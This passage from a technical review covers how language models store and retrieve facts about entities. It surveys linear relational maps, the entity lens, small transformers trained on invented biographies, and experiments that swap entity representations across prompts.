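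Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Maps for the gender associated with occupations, university degrees and personal characteristics could replace one another with a score of about 0.65, but there are only two possible answers, so always guessing the more common one would score at least 0.5. Other overlaps have nothing to do with meaning. The map for a word's first letter works on superlatives because "strongest" and "strong" begin with the same token, and several maps copy part of the subject. Christ and colleagues also expected some relations to share a property of age, but found them unrelated. The country block is more convincing because there are many possible countries and the subjects are quite different kinds of things.

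Sharing also makes the maps compressible. GPT-J's vectors have 4,096 numbers, so 47 matrices take up about 788 million parameters. Christ and colleagues trained a small network to produce all 47 maps at once. In its simpler version, the matrix for relation *R* is

$$W_R = P_o \Big( \sum_k c_k(R)\, T_k \Big) P_s$$

*P_s* reduces the subject representation to a short list of numbers, and the *T_k* are a few small tables that all relations share. The weights *c_k(R)* mix those tables according to a vector for the relation, and *P_o* expands the result to full size. Networks with under a million parameters scored higher than the 47 separate matrices, which averaged 0.41. A network this small can keep only about 100 of the subject's 4,096 dimensions, and all relations must use the same ones.

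This study measures faithfulness against the true answer rather than the model's answer, so GPT-J's mistakes lower the maps' scores. On held-out facts from the 79 relations, the compressed maps scored 0.42, compared with 0.30 for always guessing a relation's most common answer. They scored higher than this baseline on 49 relations, the same on 8 and lower on 22. The network could also produce a map for a relation it had never seen, but mostly when its training set included a similar relation. For arithmetic relations such as "number plus 6", which vary in a regular way, maps for unseen relations were right 96% of the time.

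If "country" has the same form in the vectors of landmarks and cities, the records share a format, which we wouldn't expect from a collection of separate associations. The finding also limits what we can infer from a single map. A matrix that gives the right country for the Colosseum may extract any country connected with it, in which case the model would have to select the correct one elsewhere.

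### What the offset adds

Some of that choice seems to happen in the offset *b*, which is the same for every subject. In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita (2025) removed the offset from maps of GPT-J, leaving only the matrix. Faithfulness fell from 95% to 90% for 14 relations between word forms, such as a noun and its plural, and from 61% to 40% for other relations. They also tested the colours of things in several languages in Llama-7b, where the matrix alone scored 19%, adding only an offset to the subject representation scored 45%, and the full map scored 70%.

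Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) separate the two roles more directly in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*. They tested OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, such as Australia. They combined the offset from one relation's map with the matrix from the other's. The capital offset with the largest-city matrix gave 12 correct capitals, the same number as with the capital matrix. The largest-city offset with the capital matrix gave 8 correct largest cities, compared with 12 with the largest-city matrix. The capital offset alone gave no correct capitals.

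The matrix therefore seems to bring up cities connected with Australia, while the offset pushes the answer towards capitals or big cities. This resembles the split between subject heads and relation heads in Pythia, whose contributions also add. The test is small, and Rohweder and colleagues chose *β* after looking at an earlier version that shared some of the countries. The maps also failed for 10 of the 22 capitals (giving Paris for Ivory Coast, for example), mostly in countries that appear less often in text.

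Because the offset favours a certain kind of answer, the map returns something plausible even for a subject the model has stored nothing about. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters about invented subjects, with 200 questions for each of 15 relations. They also measured how well a linear map fits each relation on real subjects. The better the fit, the more often the models made up an answer when they should have declined, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. For example, one model put the nonexistent Tedoso Hall in the United States. Lu and colleagues stress that this is only a correlation, and telling the models to admit ignorance removed most of the invented answers. The result still suggests caution about the attribute lens, which always returns a word, whether or not the vector contains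 the fact.

### Predicting which relations work

If matrices are partly interchangeable, the success of a map might depend less on the relation than on how prominent the attribute is in the subject representation. Rohweder and colleagues tested this with what they call the entity lens. They put entities of one type, such as countries, into the prompt "… is known for" and computed the model's derivatives *J_i* there, as for a linear map but with no particular relation. The lens applies these to the difference between the entity of interest, *s_e*, and each reference entity of the same type, *s_i*:

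$$\mathrm{lens}(e) = \mathrm{mean}_i\,[\,J_i\,(s_e - s_i)\,]$$

The lens should give high ranks to words that set an entity apart, such as "vodka" and "Kremlin" for Russia. Rohweder and colleagues checked how highly it ranked the model's answer to each question, such as "Moscow" for the capital. They then compared the median rank for each relation with the faithfulness of that relation's linear map, which ranged from 5% for company CEOs to 100% for countries' languages. Across 28 relations, the correlation was 0.74, although the lens never uses the relation's wording or answers.

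The correlation barely changed after controlling for the number of subjects that share an answer or how common the answer words are, or after leaving out each type of entity in turn. When the model wrote freely about each subject, correct attributes that came up often were also more likely to be among the lens's top five words. Replacing a map's matrix with a version of the lens that skips the subtraction gave the correct sport for 21 of 24 athletes, compared with 22 for the original map, but only 7 correct capitals, compared with 12.

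The result is less solid outside OLMo. In the other six models, the correlation ranged from 0.43 in GPT-J to 0.69 in Gemma 2 9B, and for GPT-J and Qwen3 8B the ordinary logit lens predicted faithfulness better. Rohweder and colleagues first got 0.34 for Qwen3 8B, traced the problem to unusually large vectors at the start of the prompt, and reached 0.66 by adding a line break. Other prompt wordings gave correlations from 0.24 to 0.73. The attributes rate, which Geva and colleagues had used to show enrichment, had a near-zero or negative correlation with faithfulness in all seven models. Having many associated words near the top of a vector is evidently a poor indicator of whether a linear map can find the one that a question requires.

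The subtraction can cancel out an attribute that the subject shares with the reference entities. For French speakers' native language, the lens ranked "French" around 47th when the reference people were not French speakers, and around 665th when all eight were. No set of reference entities is neutral for every relation, so Rohweder and colleagues prefer the version without subtraction, which gives a slightly higher correlation of 0.77 in OLMo.

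Some attributes may be prominent because of the training data. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted how often the subject and attribute of each fact appear in the same stretch of training text. They searched the roughly 2 trillion tokens used to train two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and estimated the counts for GPT-J. They then built linear maps at eight points during the OLMo models' training and measured how often edits succeeded. They preferred this measure to faithfulness because a barely trained model often gives the same word for every subject, which a map can easily match.

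The success of edits correlated at 0.82 with how often subject and attribute occurred together, compared with 0.66 for the subject's own frequency and 0.59 for the attribute's. Edits worked more than 90% of the time, on average, once a relation's pairs had occurred together about 1,000 times each in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. Whether a relation reached that threshold early or late in training made no difference. A model can also know facts that no single linear map captures well. OLMo-7B answered 84% of questions about which constellation a star belongs to correctly, but edits succeeded only 44% of the time for these facts, whose pairs occurred together only about 21 times.

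Merullo and colleagues couldn't retrain the models with altered data, so they make no causal claim. The pattern is also weaker in the newer OLMo-3-7B. Rohweder and colleagues counted the documents that contain both names and found that these counts correlated with faithfulness at 0.46, while the attribute's own frequency correlated at 0.57. The two studies measured different things, though. Merullo and colleagues looked at edits in several checkpoints, and Rohweder and colleagues looked at faithfulness in a finished model. Frequency probably matters, but it is unclear how much of the effect comes from seeing the pair together.

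### How far the scores can mislead

All of these scores count only the first token of an answer. This is harmless for many relations, because in GPT-J's vocabulary the first token identifies every answer in 33 of the 47 relations. It matters for universities, where Rohweder and colleagues found that OLMo's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people. A map that gave "University" for everyone would have a faithfulness of about 59%, the same as the map they fitted.

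When OLMo tokenizes a year such as 1743, the first token is a bare space. The linear maps for presidents' birth and election years got perfect scores because the model and the map both predicted that space. When Rohweder and colleagues moved the space into the prompt, the scores fell to 0.74 and 0.79. Without this correction, their main correlation would have been 0.42 instead of 0.74.

Having few possible answers also inflates a relation's scores. Merullo and colleagues dropped the landmark-to-continent relation because 74% of its answers were Antarctica. The relation between athletes and their sports has five possible answers in the data, so a map that only sorted people into rough groups would score well.

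A further problem is that researchers often choose a map's settings on the same subjects they use to score it. Rohweder and colleagues tried 36 combinations of layer and *β* for each relation and kept the best. They acknowledge that their figures do not estimate faithfulness on new data. Hernandez and colleagues also searched for the best layer and number of directions for each relation.

Lu and colleagues provide the most useful answer to these last two objections. They fitted the maps by regression on 75% of each relation's facts and tested them on the rest, always reading the subject halfway through the network. Average faithfulness over 28 relations was 53% to 56% in their four models, compared with 20% for always giving the most common answer. Their scores still count only first tokens, and regression can find a pattern that the model doesn't use. But Hernandez and colleagues had already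 tested whether models use the attributes, by taking maps from the model's derivatives and by editing subject representations. Together, the two studies make a good case that a matrix can read several attributes from a single subject representation, and that models use at least some of them.

Some failures probably arise before the map is applied, when the early layers build a representation of the wrong entity or of none at all. For Barry Sobel, an actor, the entity lens gave "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. For the star "rho01 Cnc", it gave "machining" and "manufacturing", because CNC is also a term for computer-controlled machine tools. No map could extract the star's constellation from such a representation.

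### Relations without a good map

GPT-J gave the right CEO for dozens of companies, but none of the linear methods that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched its answers more than 6% of the time at any layer. The methods did nearly as badly on parents' names, and the failures persisted in OLMo-3-7B. Almost every subject in these relations has a different answer, so a map cannot succeed just by sorting subjects into groups. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the model cannot encode so many possible names at one layer and uses a more complicated process for them, possibly spread over several layers.

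The method may be partly responsible, since averaging eight derivatives gives a crude estimate of a matrix with 16 million entries. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* used far more examples per relation and found linear structure where the eight-example method had reported none. At the best layer, its maps had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.69 for people, 0.58 for companies and 0.44 for films. This score is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The paper's theory gives a reason to expect linear structure, since in its small trained network each subject's vector is roughly a sum of its attributes.

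Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, also found structure that the derivatives did not capture. They trained a probe to reproduce the model's own probabilities for each answer, using only a vector from before the question. They tested properties of sentences, such as tense and truthfulness, rather than facts about entities. The probe worked much better for tense in Llama-3.1-8B than in Gemma-2-2B, and rewording a question could change the result. A low score for one map is therefore weak evidence that a relation isn't linear in the model.

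Some facts are still probably missing from the subject representation in linear form. The vector at a company's name could identify the company well enough for later layers to look up the CEO, even if no matrix could extract the CEO's name from it. The edits changed the predicted CEO in 31% of cases, five times as often as the map could recover the name. This is compatible with the name not being linearly encoded, because an edit can succeed by making the vector resemble another company's.

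## Small transformers trained on invented facts

Merullo and colleagues found that edits worked best for facts whose subject and attribute often occur together in the training text, but could not retrain the models on different text to find out why. Ordinary text also contains questions, so a model that says where Abraham Lincoln was born may have seen that question before. Researchers can solve both problems by inventing people, writing every sentence about them, and training a small transformer on the result. They then know exactly where each fact came from.

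### Memorised biographies, failed questions

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people. Each had a unique name and six attributes: a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and a city of work. They chose the names and attributes at random, except for the city of work, which was the location of the employer's headquarters. Each biography had six sentences, one for each attribute. For example, Anya Briar Forger was born in Princeton, studied at MIT and worked for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park.

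They trained a 12-layer model with 124 million parameters from scratch on the biographies. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on questions about the other half, whose biographies were also in the pretraining data.

When each person had a single biography, with the sentences always in the same order, the model memorised the text almost perfectly, correctly predicting the first token of more than 99% of the attributes. But it correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the other half of the people. Its accuracy was highest, at 33%, for birth dates, which always came first after the name. A model more than five times as large, which went through the text 1,350 times, also failed.

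Varying the text solved the problem:

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| The same sentences in five shuffled orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, in the standard order | 41% |
| Five wordings, shuffled | 96.6% |

The fixed text probably fails because the model can predict a person's attributes without relying on the name. The 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 birth cities give over 13 million combinations, so a date and a city are enough to identify more than 99% of the 100,000 people. By the time the model reaches the employer, it can predict "Meta Platforms" from "October 2, 1996" and "Princeton" as reliably as from the name. That doesn't help it answer a question that gives only the name. If the order and wording keep changing, the name is the only reliable clue. Shuffling a single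 biography once doesn't help, because the model still sees only one text about each person.

Mixing the questions about half of the people into the training text from the start raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6%, even when each person had only one fixed biography. The model learned the answers to the questions first and only later connected them with the biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying to pass the test.

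The other change was to add 100,000 "celebrities", each with five varied biographies, and to fine-tune only on questions about them. Accuracy on the original people, whose biographies stayed the same, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Replacing the celebrities with WikiBook, a dataset of ordinary English text, did not have this effect. The model seems to have learned from the celebrities' biographies to attach facts to names, and to have done the same for everyone else. Real training text includes many celebrities, so models may store facts about obscure people in an accessible form even if those people appear in only one document.

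### What the model holds when it has read only the name

To find out where the model stored the facts, Allen-Zhu and Li trained linear classifiers on the vectors in its last layer. They took these vectors at six points in each biography, one just before each attribute, and tried to predict all the attributes still to come.

With one fixed biography per person, the classifier for the employer was right about 2% of the time at every point before the sentence naming the employer, barely better than guessing. Just before the employer's name, it was right more than 99% of the time. With five varied and shuffled biographies per person, the classifiers for all six attributes were close to 100% accurate from the first point, before the text had given any attribute.

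A stricter version gave the model only a name, with no biography around it. Across all the kinds of training text, the classifiers' accuracy closely tracked the fine-tuned model's accuracy at answering questions. These probes also make a small trained change to the model's token embeddings, but the same probes failed on the models trained on fixed biographies, so that change can't explain why they succeeded on other models.

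The two kinds of model had the same architecture and had memorised the same facts, but only the kind trained on varied text passes the first two of the six tests. Training text can therefore determine whether a model forms a shared record at the name, from which later components can extract different attributes.

The city of work was the one attribute not drawn at random, because it depended on the employer. With fixed biographies, the classifier for this city was at chance until the token just before the employer's name, where it jumped to 69%. In another dataset, where the employer's sentence always came before the city's but the order otherwise varied, the classifier did much better once the employer had appeared. Models also answered questions about the city less accurately than questions about any other attribute. They had learned the real dependency between employer and city, such as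 Meta Platforms and Menlo Park, but had linked the city to the company in the text instead of to the person. Such a dependency could make a person's record less complete without making its parts constrain one another.

### How a record forms during training

Later studies have examined how models come to store facts at the name. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-layer model on similar biographies, varying the wording and sentence order throughout training. The model first learned which attribute values are common. Its performance then plateaued, for longer when there were more people, before it learned facts about individuals.

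During the plateau, the model gradually learned to attend to the name when predicting an attribute. To test whether the need to learn this caused the plateau, Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model from scratch with the attention patterns of one that had already passed it. The new model had no plateau. They argue that an error in predicting the attribute can improve what the model stores at the name only if an attention head connects the two. The extractors therefore have to form before the record does, which fits the idea of pre-caching. The plateau was also shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, which partly explains the celebrity effect.

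In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three pretrained models (Llama-3.2 with 3 billion parameters, a Pythia model and a Qwen model) on one fixed biography for each of 10,000 invented people. Llama answered 35.9% of new questions correctly when trained on the biographies first and the questions afterwards, and 74.7% when trained on a mix of the two. In a conference version from March 2026, Zhang and colleagues break these figures down by attribute. After two-stage training, accuracy fell from 78.9% for the birth date, which came first, to 16.4% for the employer, which came fifth. After mixed training, it fell only from 89.0% to 64.8%.

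They also compared the vector Llama builds from a biography with the one it builds from a question about the same fact. For the person's job, 76% of the pairs were similar after mixed training and 20% after two-stage training. They chose the directions for this comparison partly to separate failed answers from successful ones, so a clear gap isn't surprising. A classifier trained on vectors from questions gave more convincing evidence. In the two-stage model, it recovered most of the facts from vectors for full biographies but few from vectors for questions. When the researchers cut the biography to the sentence about the job, the classifier's accuracy fell to within 10 points of its accuracy on questions. The form of the question therefore mattered much less than the missing sentences. This is the same failure that Allen-Zhu and Li found.

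How much variety a model needs in its training texts depends on how the texts differ and how long it trains. Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, trained tiny 4-layer transformers on 100 facts, each a pair of tokens inserted into random filler text. Each fact appeared in between one and nine of ten kinds of filler. With very little variety, the models could fail on facts in a new kind of filler however long they trained. More variety slowed learning at first but gave better results in the end. The researchers traced the recall failures to the embedding and unembedding layers together, since improving only one of them did not help.

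*Hubble* (2025) provides some evidence from a larger model, with 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens that included paraphrased biographies. An attacker who knew only a person's name could extract private details more accurately from this model than from one trained on the biographies in their original wording. An attacker who already knew every other fact about the person did slightly worse with the model trained on paraphrases, at 89%. This is what one would expect if paraphrasing makes a model associate facts more with the name and less with the surrounding text.

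### Stacking a subject's attributes in one vector

These experiments show when a model can read attributes from a name, but not how one vector could hold several attributes and still let the model pick the right one. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* gives a construction for this and proves that it works.

There are *N* subjects and *R* relations. Each relation matches the subjects one-to-one, at random, with attributes from a common pool of *N*. The theorem states that a transformer with a single layer can answer all *N* × *R* questions if its vectors have

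$$d = 6R\log N + 1$$

dimensions. The width of its MLP only has to grow in proportion to *R* log *N*.

The logarithm is to base 2. If *N* = 1,024, then log *N* = 10, and each attribute gets a code of 6 × 10 = 60 entries, each either +1 or −1. The dot product of a code with itself is 60, and the proof shows that the codes can be chosen so that the dot product of any two different codes is between −45 and 45. The network can therefore always identify the right attribute by finding the largest dot product. With natural logarithms, the codes would have only about 42 entries, and the proof's estimate would no longer guarantee that they are all far enough apart.

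With three relations, *d* is 6 × 3 × 10 + 1 = 181. The vector for a subject such as Michael Jordan is a stack of three codes, say for his sport, country and league, followed by a zero. The vector for a relation is 180 zeros followed by its number *j*, which is 2 for "country". Attention adds the two vectors together, which gives the three codes followed by the number 2. The MLP then applies the same formula to every entry *v* in each block *ℓ*:

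$$[\,v - 2|j-\ell|\,]_+ - [\,-v - 2|j-\ell|\,]_+$$

The brackets turn negative numbers into zero. In the country block, *ℓ* equals *j*, so the formula gives back *v*. In the other two blocks, it subtracts at least 2 from a number that is at most 1, so both brackets are zero. When the MLP adds up the three blocks, only the code for the United States is left.

This MLP contains no information about Jordan and works for any subject whose vector has the same layout. If the number of subjects doubled to 2,048, the vectors would grow only from 181 to 199 dimensions.

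The network in the example answers 1,024 × 3 = 3,072 questions with vectors of 181 numbers, but it doesn't compress the facts. The table of subject vectors has 1,024 × 181 numbers, or about 185,000, which is about 60 for each fact. The part of the network that does the computing is smaller than it would be if the facts were in the network's other weights, but, as the paper points out, the total number of parameters is about the same.

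The paper also describes a version with no MLP and one attention head for each relation. Each head attends to the subject only when the question is about its relation, and then copies the corresponding block. These heads are more selective than the extractors in Pythia 2.8B, where a head such as L22H17 extracts "basketball" regardless of the question.

### Freezing the selector

A proof that such a network exists doesn't show that training would find it. To test this, the researchers trained single-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects with up to 16 relations. When the subject vectors could change during training, 128 dimensions were enough to learn every fact. The theorem's formula gives 1,153 dimensions for 16 relations, which is sufficient but more than necessary. When the researchers fixed the subject vectors at random values and trained only the rest of the network, learning 16 relations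 took 512 dimensions.

They then looked for the stacked structure in the networks with trainable vectors. For each relation, they fitted a linear map from subject vectors to attributes, and it worked almost perfectly on subjects left out of the fitting. When they used these maps to change one attribute in a subject's vector, the network's answer about that attribute changed and its other answers mostly stayed the same.

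The best test gave the network new facts. The researchers froze the trained network and assigned every subject new, random attributes. Without training on these, they used the fitted maps to calculate a new vector for each subject that would encode its new attributes. The frozen MLP answered a substantial share of the new questions correctly, which it could not have done if it had stored the old facts itself. The same procedure gave accuracy close to chance on a network trained with fixed random vectors, because that network had stored its facts elsewhere.

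A network with too few dimensions, 48 for 16 relations, was right 59% of the time, and 84% of its errors were other attributes of the same subject. If its errors were random, less than 0.4% would be of this kind. A network with fixed subject vectors and similar accuracy made such errors 39% of the time. Pythia's high ranking of "United States" when the question is about Jordan's league looks similar, but the paper leaves testing whether hallucinations in pretrained models arise this way to future work.

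Chained questions, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?", are harder for this kind of storage. To answer in one go, the network needs either an MLP whose width grows with the number of facts or a subject vector large enough to hold the answer to every possible chain, and the number of chains grows exponentially with their length. If the network writes out the intermediate names, each name brings in its own vector, and a single layer is enough. In the experiments, networks with trainable vectors that wrote out the steps were nearly perfect on chains of up to four relations. Without the steps, accuracy fell sharply as the chains got longer.

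### Facts in the weights

The usual theoretical account puts the facts in the weights of the attention and MLP layers. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, give every token a random vector that never changes. A matrix can then store a set of pairs, each linking an input *x* to an output *f(x)*, as a sum:

$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, e_x^{T}$$

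Here *e* is an input's vector and *u* an output's. Multiplying *W* by *e_x* gives the correct output's vector plus a little noise from all the other pairs, because random high-dimensional vectors are nearly orthogonal. A *d* × *d* matrix can store roughly *d*² pairs in this way, up to logarithmic factors.

One construction for storing facts is a transformer whose attention adds the subject and relation vectors and whose MLP then looks up the attribute for that combination. The number of MLP weights has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of facts, so doubling the subjects from 1,024 to 2,048 would roughly double the MLP, whereas the selector's MLP would hardly change. Any method provably has to store at least about as many bits as the facts contain. In experiments, the number of facts a one-layer transformer could learn grew linearly with its parameters, and it could store facts in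 attention weights instead of MLP weights.

In this lookup account, the vector for Jordan only identifies him, so the fourth test can't distinguish a lookup table from a stack of attributes. The linear maps and the frozen network can distinguish them, and in small transformers with trainable vectors the results support the stack. Why training produces a stack is an open question. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) argues that none of the usual explanations works, because a lookup table can be just as compact and easier for training to find.

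Pretrained models could well use both a lookup table in the weights and a stacked vector. The small transformers have one token per subject, so training can write the attributes directly into that token's vector. "Michael Jordan" has no such token, so a model has to build his vector from the vectors for "Michael" and "Jordan", which it also uses for other people with those names. Some layer's weights must link the pair of names to his attributes. In the athlete study, the early MLP layers seemed to do this, and later components only had to select the requested attribute. On this view, the lookup table produces the stacked vector, and the extractors read it.

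The probe results for pretrained models in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* are consistent with this combination, since the score for people was 0.44 at the token embeddings and 0.69 at the best layer. The paper describes this evidence as only correlational, since nobody has run the frozen-selector test on a large pretrained model.

Fine-tuning experiments by Zucchet and colleagues give more direct evidence about where the model stores facts. When they trained the model on new people, it quickly lost many of the facts about the old ones, but its attention patterns barely changed. They also reproduced this forgetting in a small MLP with no attention. The damage therefore seems to be in the MLP weights that store the facts, not in the attention that retrieves them.

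A model might also look up some facts only after it has processed the relation, as in the construction of Nichani and colleagues. GPT-J may retrieve the names of chief executives this way.

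## Moving an entity's representation from one question to another

The test that gave a small frozen transformer new facts rewrote its subject vectors. A simpler version can be run on large pretrained models and needs no new facts. The experimenter records a model's internal state at a name in one question, inserts it at a different name in another question, and checks whether the model answers as if the second question had named the first entity. If this works for many questions, the state has fan-out, meaning that many different later computations use it.

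A name at the start of a prompt has the same vector whatever question follows, so the informative experiments record the vector of a name that comes after other words, such as a different question.

### Swapping cities, whole or in part

The benchmark *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) made such swaps a common test. It contains 3,552 cities, 928 Nobel laureates, and several hundred each of verbs, physical objects and occupations. Every entity has at least four attributes. For cities, these are country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude.

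The experimenters tested Llama2-7B. They give it the prompt "Paris is in the continent of" and replace the vector at "Paris", or part of it, with one from "Tokyo is a large city" or from a question about another attribute of Tokyo. The Cause score is how often the target attribute changes as intended, here from Europe to Asia. The Iso score, for isolation, is how often the other attributes stay the same. For example, "People in Paris speak" should still lead to French. The overall score is the average of the two.

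Replacing the whole vector scored only about 40%, but a low score is expected if the model uses a single representation of an entity for every question. If the swap turned Paris into Tokyo in every answer, Cause would be 100% and Iso about zero, for an average of 50%. Since Iso can't be negative, an average of 40% also means that at most about 80% of the answers followed the swap.

Swapping part of the vector worked better. The best method was trained to find a small set of directions, about 4% of the vector's dimensions, that would change one attribute and leave the others alone. It scored 60.1% on entities it had not seen in training and 65.6% on new wordings. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) mentions the risk that a trained method can find directions that change an answer through some unrelated pathway. Methods that don't learn from the desired answers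 did worse. Sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, scored under 49%. *SAEBench* (2025) has since included RAVEL's two scores in a wider set of tests for autoencoders. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) found that autoencoder features were no better than the vector's raw dimensions on four other tasks.

All five methods that learned from labelled examples had trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude, though language and continent could be separated. Neither latitude nor longitude implies the other, so they may overlap because both answers are numbers of the same kind. Separation improved with depth. For the country attribute, Iso rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16 of 32.

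The Iso score is higher when changing one attribute leaves the others unchanged, as with the fields of a database row. If the parts of a model's state constrained one another, changing a European city's country to Japan would also change its continent to Asia, and RAVEL would count that as a failure. A high score is therefore evidence that the attributes are separate, but not that the model has a world model in the stronger sense.

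### Swapped vectors against swapped text

A natural way to test a swap is to compare the model's answer with the one it gives when the text names the other entity. Wang and Xu (2025), in *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, did this with Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. They recorded the vectors for a name in a prompt about an unrelated relation and used them to replace the vectors for the name in a second prompt. For example, if Japan's vectors from a question about its language replace France's in "The capital of France is", the answer should be Tokyo.

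Across six relations, the two answers matched in 92.4% to 97.1% of cases when the prompt put the relation before the name, and in 95.3% to 97.3% when the name came first. With the name first, the question cannot have affected the recorded vectors, so those mismatches probably come from the method, which writes a single vector over every token of the name. Moving a state from one question to another therefore seems to have lowered the match rate by at most about five points.

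However, the swap covered layers 0 to 14 of 32, and the lowest layers contain little more than the tokens. Replacing the representations in those layers is close to editing the text, so almost any model would pass this test. Wang and Xu also scored only the first token of each answer, and only for facts that the model already completed correctly.

*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) shows more clearly how far into the model the name's vector affects the answer. Agarwal tested four models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters on short prompts about capitals, languages, plurals and other simple relations. In a question about capitals, replacing the vector at "France" with Japan's gave Tokyo 90% to 100% of the time in early and middle layers, but only 2% to 4% of the time in late ones. Patching the last token of the prompt showed the opposite pattern. In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers,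 the switch came at around layers 20 to 22. The swaps were between questions about the same relation, so they show when the model uses the name's vector but don't test whether that vector works in a question about a different relation.

Agarwal also moved the question while leaving the entity in place. He took the vector at the last token of a prompt about Japan's language and inserted it at the last token of a prompt about France's capital. In the best middle layer of each model, the answer was French in 79% to 86% of cases and Japanese in at most 11%. The inserted vector changed which attribute the model looked up, but not the country. We would expect this if the name's vector can be used to answer either question, though the model could also have used the name to look up the language elsewhere.

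### Why a changed answer is weak evidence

All these scores are based on the model's top-ranked answer. Muratore and Mathis point out that the usual measure, interchange intervention accuracy, depends only on the output, not on how the model reached it. Experimenters apply the same kind of test to edits made by inverting a linear map, to inserting a single neuron, and to swapping Texas for California, which makes a model answer Sacramento.

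Some tests count a swap as successful if the top answer changes. If "Tokyo" needs a push of 2 to pass "Paris", then pushes of 2.1 and 20 both count as complete successes, and a push of 1.9 as a complete failure. The score doesn't show whether the inserted state had the same effect as the name itself would have.

A changed answer can be right for the wrong reason. Suppose that inserting one company's vector makes its chief executive's name more likely in every sentence. A question about the chief executive would then get the right answer, and the model would seem to have extracted the requested attribute. But the insertion would also make the executive's name more likely in answer to a question about the company's headquarters, where it is wrong. We can distinguish this effect from attribute extraction only by measuring the size of the change and comparing two questions about the same entity.

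### Replacing SLIB with JDeveloper

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*, measured both. Their example replaces SLIB, a software library, with JDeveloper, an Oracle tool written in Java. One question asks who developed the software, and the other asks which programming language it is written in. They score the same two answers, "Oracle Corporation" and "Java", for both questions. They chose this example from an earlier set of materials because it reads well, and they give no separate results for it.

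For each question, let *c* be the log probability of the answer to that question minus the log probability of the other answer. The developer question therefore measures Oracle against Java, and the language question measures Java against Oracle. Replacing the name changes this contrast by

$$\delta c = c_{\text{JDeveloper}} - c_{\text{SLIB}}$$

The unit is the nat, and a change of one nat multiplies the odds between the two answers by about 2.7.

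The aim is to predict *δc* for the developer question using only other questions. Chen and colleagues ran two questions about the programming language with SLIB and then with JDeveloper, and recorded how the replacement changed the model's internal vectors halfway through the layers. They averaged the two changes, giving more weight to the question whose internal state was closer to the developer question's. They then added the result to the developer question, which still named SLIB, and let the remaining layers run as usual. The changes covered the name and the tokens after it, lined up by position. If *δĉ* is the shift this produces, the score is the share of the error it removes compared with predicting no change at all:

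$$1 - \frac{\text{mean}\,|\widehat{\delta c} - \delta c|}{\text{mean}\,|\delta c|}$$

A score of 100% means that the borrowed change had exactly the same effect as writing the new name. Unlike a count of changed answers, this score penalises effects that are too strong as well as those that are too weak.

Each replacement has a shift for both questions, so we can separate what the questions share from what is specific to each. Let *δc₁* be the shift for the developer question, *δc₂* the shift for the language question, *h* the shared part and *s* the question-specific part. Then

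$$\delta c_1 = s + h, \qquad \delta c_2 = s - h$$

The sign of *h* flips because the two questions put the answers in opposite order.

As an invented example, suppose the new name moves the developer question 3 nats towards Oracle and the language question 1 nat towards Oracle. The right answer to the language question is Java, so *δc₁* = 3 and *δc₂* = −1. Then *h* = 2, so both questions move 2 nats towards Oracle, and *s* = 1, so each also moves 1 nat towards its own right answer.

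A method that perfectly reproduced only the shared shift would predict 2 and −2. It would be wrong by 1 nat on each question, while predicting no change would be wrong by 3 and 1 nats, an average of 2. The method would therefore halve the average error without showing that the model distinguishes the two questions.

### How much of the shift carries over

Chen and colleagues applied this to 140 questions in 35 groups, each with two relations and two replacements, mostly on models with 0.5 to 2 billion parameters. The borrowed change removed 45% of the error in Qwen2.5-0.5B, 49% in Llama-3.2-1B and 22% in Gemma-2-2B. Borrowing the change for a different replacement (Apache Derby to OpenLayers, in the example) made the predictions worse than predicting no change in all three models, so the effect depends on which entity is the replacement.

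Gemma scored low largely because the plain text left out the special token that normally opens its input. With that token restored, the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma models removed 58% to 69% of the error across three sets of entities. The token also made the real shifts larger, so the percentages with and without it are not strictly comparable.

In the first 35 groups, the overall error and the question-specific error can behave differently. All rows use changes recorded under the other relation's questions, and a negative number means the change made the error larger.

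| Model | Input | Overall error removed | Question-specific error removed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | plain | 45.2% | 8.7% (−13.5 to 28.9) |
| Llama 1B | plain | 49.4% | −11.4% (−42.7 to 9.9) |
| Llama 1B | with start token | 56.5% | 8.3% (−20.4 to 31.2) |
| Gemma 2B | plain | 22.4% | −9.8% (−33.9 to 10.3) |
| Gemma 2B | with start token | 67.8% | 35.9% (20.9 to 48.2) |
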